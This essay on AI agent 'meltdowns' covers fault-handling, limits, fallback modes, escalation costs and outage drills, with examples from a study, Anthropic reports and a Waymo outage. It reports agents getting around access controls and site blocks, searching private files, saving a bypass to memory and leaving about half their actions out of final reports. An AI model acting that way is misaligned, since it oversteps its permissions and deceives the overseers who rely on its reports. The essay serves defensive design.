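Agents often look for a way around an obstacle when they should stop. *Agent Meltdowns* (Jha, Triedman and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents respond when something ordinary goes wrong during a simple job, such as summarising a file. The faults themselves were harmless, and there was no attacker. The paper defines an "accidental meltdown" as an unsafe or harmful response to such a fault, for example searching private files, getting around an access control or misleading the user about the result.

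The paper reports at least one behaviour of medium or high severity in 1,297 of 2,000 runs (65%). It reports one such behaviour across 406 successful runs without a fault. The table leaves out a small pilot with Claude Code.

| Fault | Runs with a meltdown |
|---|---|
| A website replies that it has received too many requests | 92% |
| Only an administrator may read the file | 89% |
| The file doesn't exist | 81% |
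| The agent lacks permission to read the file | 80% |
| The web page doesn't exist | 70% |
| The page arrives incomplete | 14% |
| A program needs software that isn't installed | 11% |

In a trial run while a team was setting up a study, an agent looked on a researcher's website for a text file that didn't exist. It found the researcher's code repositories and read every text file in them, including a safety benchmark with requests for instructions on making a bioweapon. OpenAI blocked the account, and the matter eventually reached the university's administration and campus security.

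The 65% includes plans that agents never carried out and advice to users to loosen a file's permissions, so it isn't a rate of serious harm. Several of the agents had full access to the machine they ran on, and no user was there to answer questions. An AI model labelled the runs. A second model relabelled 150 of the runs that the first had labelled as meltdowns, and it also found a meltdown in 82% of them.

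Better models may not solve the problem. Five of the 13 kinds of behaviour became more common with each newer or larger GPT model, and more reasoning effort didn't reduce meltdowns. In the Claude Code pilot, 53 of 80 runs with Claude Opus 4.8 contained a meltdown. In one of these runs, the agent found its access to a website blocked and stopped. A setting that makes the agent persist until it reaches its goal then restarted it. The agent got around the block and saved the method in its memory, where later sessions could find it.

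The final report to the user omitted about half of the behaviours, including 41% of those the agent had successfully carried out. An operator therefore has to check the action log.

Developers see similar behaviour in their own work. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) describes cases in which Claude worked around restrictions on real websites, for example to reach data that required a fee or an access token. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal. Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that the company gave neither the number of incidents nor the share of runs affected, so its account does not show how often this happens. Anthropic has switched off live internet access in its internal evaluations until it confirms that its new monitoring reliably catches such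 behaviour.

The harness, or the system the agent acts on, therefore has to enforce a stop when something goes wrong, because instructing the agent to stop is not enough. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment. When it detects one, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. A classifier can make mistakes too, so operators should also have limits that don't depend on recognising bad behaviour.

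### Limits, reversible actions and saved states

A speed limit caps the number of wrong decisions at the hourly limit multiplied by the hours until somebody notices. After two weeks without the register, the lender would have about 3,000 alerts waiting. Suppose the register comes back with holdings as fractions, and the agent starts clearing every alert. Without a limit, it might clear all 3,000 within an hour. If the limit were 60 an hour and somebody noticed after three hours, it would clear at most 180. At that rate the whole backlog would take 50 working hours, so the lender could raise the limit once people had checked the first 60 results.

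A spending limit works the same way. If each register extract costs 2 euros, a normal day costs 600 euros. With a daily cap of 1,000 euros, an agent stuck in a loop can't push the day's bill more than 400 euros above normal.

Limits on the number of steps are harder to set. By Jha and colleagues' preliminary estimate, stopping every run after 10 steps would have prevented 20% of meltdowns but cut off 11% of successful, fault-free runs. Stopping after 3 steps would have prevented 70% and cut off 50%. A limit for each type of task would probably work better, because faults typically made runs two to three times as long as normal. If a screening run usually takes 50 steps, the harness could pause it at 100.

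Restricting what an agent can do limits the damage from a single error. The lender could refer every loan above 250,000 euros to a person, give the agent read-only access to the watchlist, and prevent it from changing its own permissions.

Errors also do less damage if people can undo them. The agent could mark a company as cleared a day before the loan goes out, so that people have time to withdraw the decision. It could move files to an archive instead of deleting them, and hold emails in an outbox for ten minutes before sending them. Actions that nobody can undo, such as a payment to an outside account, need stricter limits or a person's approval.

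A saved state lets the operator return the agent to a point before the trouble began. It should include the agent's memory, the version of its harness and the queue of unfinished work. Restoring these doesn't reverse the changes the agent made in other systems, so the harness also needs a list of all those changes and a way to undo each one. After the register outage, the lender could restore the memory from the day before the attack, which would remove any notes about working from scanned documents.

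### Fallback modes

A fallback mode restricts how an agent works when the operator can no longer trust its normal behaviour. The lender might define three such modes.

| Mode | What the agent may do | What triggers it |
|---|---|---|
| No clearing | Flag companies and put all other alerts on hold | A required source hasn't answered for ten minutes, or its data is more than a day old |
| Collecting only | Gather documents but decide nothing | Canary tasks keep failing when rerun, or the number of flags is far outside its usual range |
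| Stopped | Nothing; new alerts wait | The agent tries to go beyond its permissions or reaches its spending limit |

The triggers are symptoms, so the same mode works whether the cause is a cyberattack, a flood or an unpaid invoice. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) suggests another possible trigger, the entropy of an agent's latest tool calls, which measures how varied they are. The paper uses it to detect a "meltdown" in a different sense, the point in a long task when an agent starts looping and contradicting itself.

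The harness should switch to a fallback mode automatically, and only a person should be able to switch back. A false trigger then causes some delay. If the lender handles 30 alerts an hour and "No clearing" starts by mistake for two hours, about 60 alerts have to wait. That seems acceptable, unless false triggers happen so often that staff start switching back without checking.

### Deciding when evidence is missing

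For the lender, the most important trigger is probably a missing source. Akhtyamov also simulated 23,000 lending cases in which some data providers didn't respond. In 3,582 of them (15.6%), a source needed for the compliance decision didn't respond, so the case should have gone to a person. A version of the pipeline that ignored missing sources decided 55.1% of these cases anyway. Akhtyamov calls these "silent decisions", and an ordinary accuracy score can't detect them.

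Adding a checking layer cut silent decisions from 55.1% to 6.5% and missed flags from 15.3% to 3.5%. But the layer was hypothetical. Akhtyamov assumed that it would detect each error with a probability of 85% and correct a detected error with a probability of 92%, so it would fix 78% of errors (0.85 × 0.92). Missed flags and false positives both fell by almost exactly that share, so these results mostly follow from the assumption. Silent decisions fell by 88%, but that result also depends on the assumed layer. Like Akhtyamov's simulated rule changes, this test involved no language model, so the 55.1% isn't an estimate for real agents either.

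The lender can prevent most silent decisions with ordinary code. The harness lists the sources each decision needs and rejects a "clear" decision unless all have responded. To tell an empty result from a failed search, it can also look up a company whose owners the lender already knows. If that search comes back empty too, the register isn't working. If sources were missing as often as in the simulation, this check would hold back about 47 of the lender's 300 alerts a day.

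### When to continue, pause or escalate

Holding an alert has a cost too, so the lender needs a rule for choosing between continuing, waiting for the source to return and asking a person. Let *C* be the cost of a wrong decision and *d* the cost of one day's delay. The expected costs are:

- Continue: *pC*, where *p* is the chance that the agent is wrong under present conditions.
- Pause: *dt* + *p*₀*C*, where *t* is the number of days until conditions return to normal and *p*₀ is the agent's usual chance of error.
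- Escalate: *h* + *dw* + *qC*, where *h* is the cost of a person's time, *w* is the wait for that person in days, and *q* is the person's chance of error.

The lender should choose the option with the lowest expected cost. Suppose a wrongly cleared company costs 20,000 euros on average, a day's delay costs 30 euros, and a review costs 40 euros. The agent and a reviewer are each normally wrong 0.1% of the time. When the register is offline, the agent can use last month's copy, but the agent's error rate then rises to 1%.

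| Situation | Continue | Pause | Escalate | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Register working, reviewer free in half a day | €20 | No reason to | €75 | Continue |
| Register back in a day, reviewer free in half a day | €200 | €50 | €75 | Pause |
| Register back in ten days, reviewer free in half a day | €200 | €320 | €75 | Escalate |
| Register back in ten days, reviewer free in eight days | €200 | €320 | €300 | Continue |

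The situation in the last row can develop quickly. If the lender sends all 300 alerts a day to a team that can review 60, the queue grows by 240 a day. After two days, the team would need eight days to clear the backlog, even if no new alerts arrived.

The cheapest choice in that row is to clear companies using month-old data, but sanctions law may forbid this, so the lender should apply the rule only to lawful options. It should also look for ways to reduce the cost of errors. For example, if the loan won't be paid out for another two weeks, the agent can clear the company provisionally and check it again before then. A wrong provisional decision might cost 500 euros in wasted paperwork, so continuing would cost 5 euros on average.

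In an unforeseen event, nobody knows *p*. The agent's confidence is a poor guide, since agents often accept wrong values that look plausible. But the lender can work out how high *p* would have to be to change the decision. If the register will be back in a day, pausing is cheaper than continuing whenever *p* is above 0.25% (50/20,000). The compliance officer doesn't need to know whether *p* is 1% or 5%, because pausing is cheaper either way. A realistic estimate of how long the outage will last matters more, and the lender should repeat the calculation whenever that estimate changes.

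### When every agent asks for help at once

Operators often plan for a person to take over when an agent is unsure. This works if agents run into trouble at different times, but a shared emergency affects them all at once.

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco. According to Fortune (2025), some of Waymo's self-driving taxis stopped in the middle of intersections, forcing other cars to swerve around them. Mijares Torres (2025), in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*, reported that the taxis stopped mid-ride across the city.

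The cars did have a rule for traffic lights without power. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars treat such an intersection as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but may occasionally request a confirmation check first. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. But so many lights were out that these requests spiked and formed a backlog, and some cars added to the congestion while they waited for answers.

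Waymo had introduced the checks as a precaution during its early deployment, and says they worked in smaller outages. It blames the gridlock mainly on the size of the outage and the number of dark signals. That may be right, but Waymo doesn't say how many requests the cars made, how long they waited for answers or how many people were available to respond, so outsiders can't check how much the backlog contributed.

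Suppose an operator has 1,000 agents and each asks for help every 200 minutes. That makes 5 requests a minute, so staff who can handle 10 a minute can easily keep up. If an emergency makes each agent ask every 10 minutes, 100 requests arrive each minute and the backlog grows by 90 a minute. After an hour, 5,400 requests are waiting, and a new one will take nine hours to reach the front of the queue.

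If each agent stops until it gets an answer, the queue can't grow that long, because a waiting agent makes no new requests. The queue settles at about 900 agents, each waiting about 90 minutes, while the other 100 work. For a taxi service, that could mean 900 cars stopped in the road.

Reducing the number of requests is usually cheaper than hiring ten times as many staff, which would also solve the problem but leave them idle 95% of the time on normal days. If 95% of the requests have the same cause and one decision can answer them all, only 5 a minute are left. The operator can also take agents out of service. If each agent makes one request every 10 minutes, the staff can support 100 agents, so the other 900 should go somewhere safe without having to ask anyone.

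Waymo used both approaches. During the outage, it paused its service in the area, had the cars pull over and park, and returned them to depots in waves. Afterwards, it began updating the fleet with information about regional outages so that the cars could cross dark intersections more decisively. It also promised to revise its emergency procedures and continue training first responders, but didn't mention adding more people to answer requests.

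The new information should help in the next power cut, but an earthquake would raise different questions. The researchers Missy Cummings and Philip Koopman argue in a Reuters report, *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2025), that robotaxi companies should need extra permits once their fleets exceed a certain size, to ensure they can deal with large-scale failures. An operator of office agents could set itself a similar rule: each time it doubles the number of agents, it tests whether it can handle an emergency that affects many of them at once.

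The lender has an advantage over a taxi company because most of its alerts can wait. When the register goes down, the lender should send people only the alerts where delay is expensive and hold the rest for its agents to process when the register returns. It should then restart the agents in stages, since sixty of them querying the register at once could overload it again.

### When stopping is dangerous

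A self-driving car that stops in an intersection may be in more danger, and cause more trouble, than one that keeps moving slowly. The safe fallback is to park out of the way, which the car can do only if it can still drive. Every agent needs a similarly defined safe state that it can reach without help.

When a software agent stops, the danger often comes from how other systems respond. If the lender's payment system pays out any loan that has no flag, it will pay out new loans unscreened when the screening agent stops. The payment system should require a "cleared" record before paying out a loan, so that no loans go out while the agent is stopped.

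An agent can also stop halfway through a job. If the harness stops it after it has deleted the old watchlist but before it has loaded the new one, other agents would screen companies against an empty list. The agent should load and check the new list before deleting the old one, and the harness should let it finish or undo a short group of steps before stopping it.

Some agents protect against a hazard that continues if they switch off. If a sensor fails, an agent that watches for leaks while a ship takes on liquid hydrogen should stop the flow of fuel, or hand over to a person who has confirmed that they are watching, before it switches itself off. In the stopping rule, *d* is so high in such cases that even a short wait for a person may be worse than a cautious action by the agent.

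### Outage drills

An operator can find out whether its limits and fallback modes work by breaking something on purpose. Software engineers call this fault injection, or chaos engineering when they do it to a system in live use. A drill for the lender could go like this:

1. Write down the expected result. For example, the agent stops clearing companies within ten minutes of losing the register, and staff receive one warning instead of 300.
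2. Run the drill in a copy of the system, with invented companies and no route to the outside world.
3. Make the register return errors, nothing at all, or last month's data.
4. Compare the log of what the agent did with the expected result.
5. Restore the register, and check the agent's memory and permissions for anything left over.
6. Fix what went wrong and repeat the drill.
7. Repeat it on a small share of live alerts, with somebody ready to end it at once.

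The test environment from *Agent Meltdowns* is public and can be used for the third step. It intercepts an agent's web requests and file operations and returns errors with a probability the operator sets, without any changes to the agent. After the incident with campus security, Jha and colleagues released their code with outside connections switched off by default.

A few runs can reveal a common failure but may miss a rare one. If an agent misbehaves in 65% of runs, five runs will almost certainly show it. If it misbehaves in 11%, as with missing software, there is a 56% chance that five runs will miss it, and the operator would need about 30 runs to bring that chance below 5%. *Agent Meltdowns* tested only one fault at a time. Drills should combine some faults, for example by taking the register offline on a day when the compliance officer is away.

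They should also include problems that, unlike AGNI's curated changes, have no solution, so the agent should stop and say why.

The drill also has to include the people. The lender could send its reviewers a day's worth of emergency requests in one afternoon and measure how many they answer and how many they get right. Small drills can be falsely reassuring. Waymo's confirmation checks had worked in small outages, so a test that darkened a few traffic lights would probably have gone well. If a full-size drill is impractical, the operator can measure how often one agent asks for help during the fault and multiply by the number of agents.

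### How much agents should handle themselves

One view is that agents should handle most incidents on their own, because people are slow, expensive and too few to help when an emergency affects many agents at once. Waymo's experience partly supports this, since its cars successfully crossed thousands of dark traffic signals and their requests for confirmation caused part of the delay.

The opposing view is that automation creates incidents that wouldn't otherwise happen. A power cut also disrupts a city full of human drivers, but that city doesn't have a fleet of taxis that all depend on a response from the same company. The host of a discussion on the radio station KQED made this point, describing San Francisco as vulnerable because of both its old electrical infrastructure and the new fleet. *Agent Meltdowns* provides the clearest evidence for this view, because it shows that an agent can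 turn a trivial problem, such as a missing file, into a serious one by searching private data or emailing strangers.

An operator can compare the two views in money. Suppose an agent that handles an incident alone saves 500 euros of staff time, but sometimes causes a new incident that costs 50,000 euros. Letting the agent try is worthwhile only if it causes a new incident in fewer than 1 in 100 attempts. Neither Waymo's account nor *Agent Meltdowns* contains the figures needed to make this calculation for agents in ordinary use. An operator can estimate them from its own logs, but would need well over a thousand incidents to reliably distinguish a rate of 1 in 100 from 1 in 200.

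Until it has them, the operator should probably let agents handle only failures for which it has chosen and rehearsed a response, such as waiting and retrying when a website reports too many requests, or treating an intersection with dark traffic lights as a four-way stop. The evidence so far gives little reason to trust agents to improvise, for example by trying proxies until one gets through. The operator can add rehearsed responses to the list after each drill, which also reduces the number of requests that reach people in an emergency. For anything not on the list, the agent should go to its safe state and report what it was doing when it stopped.
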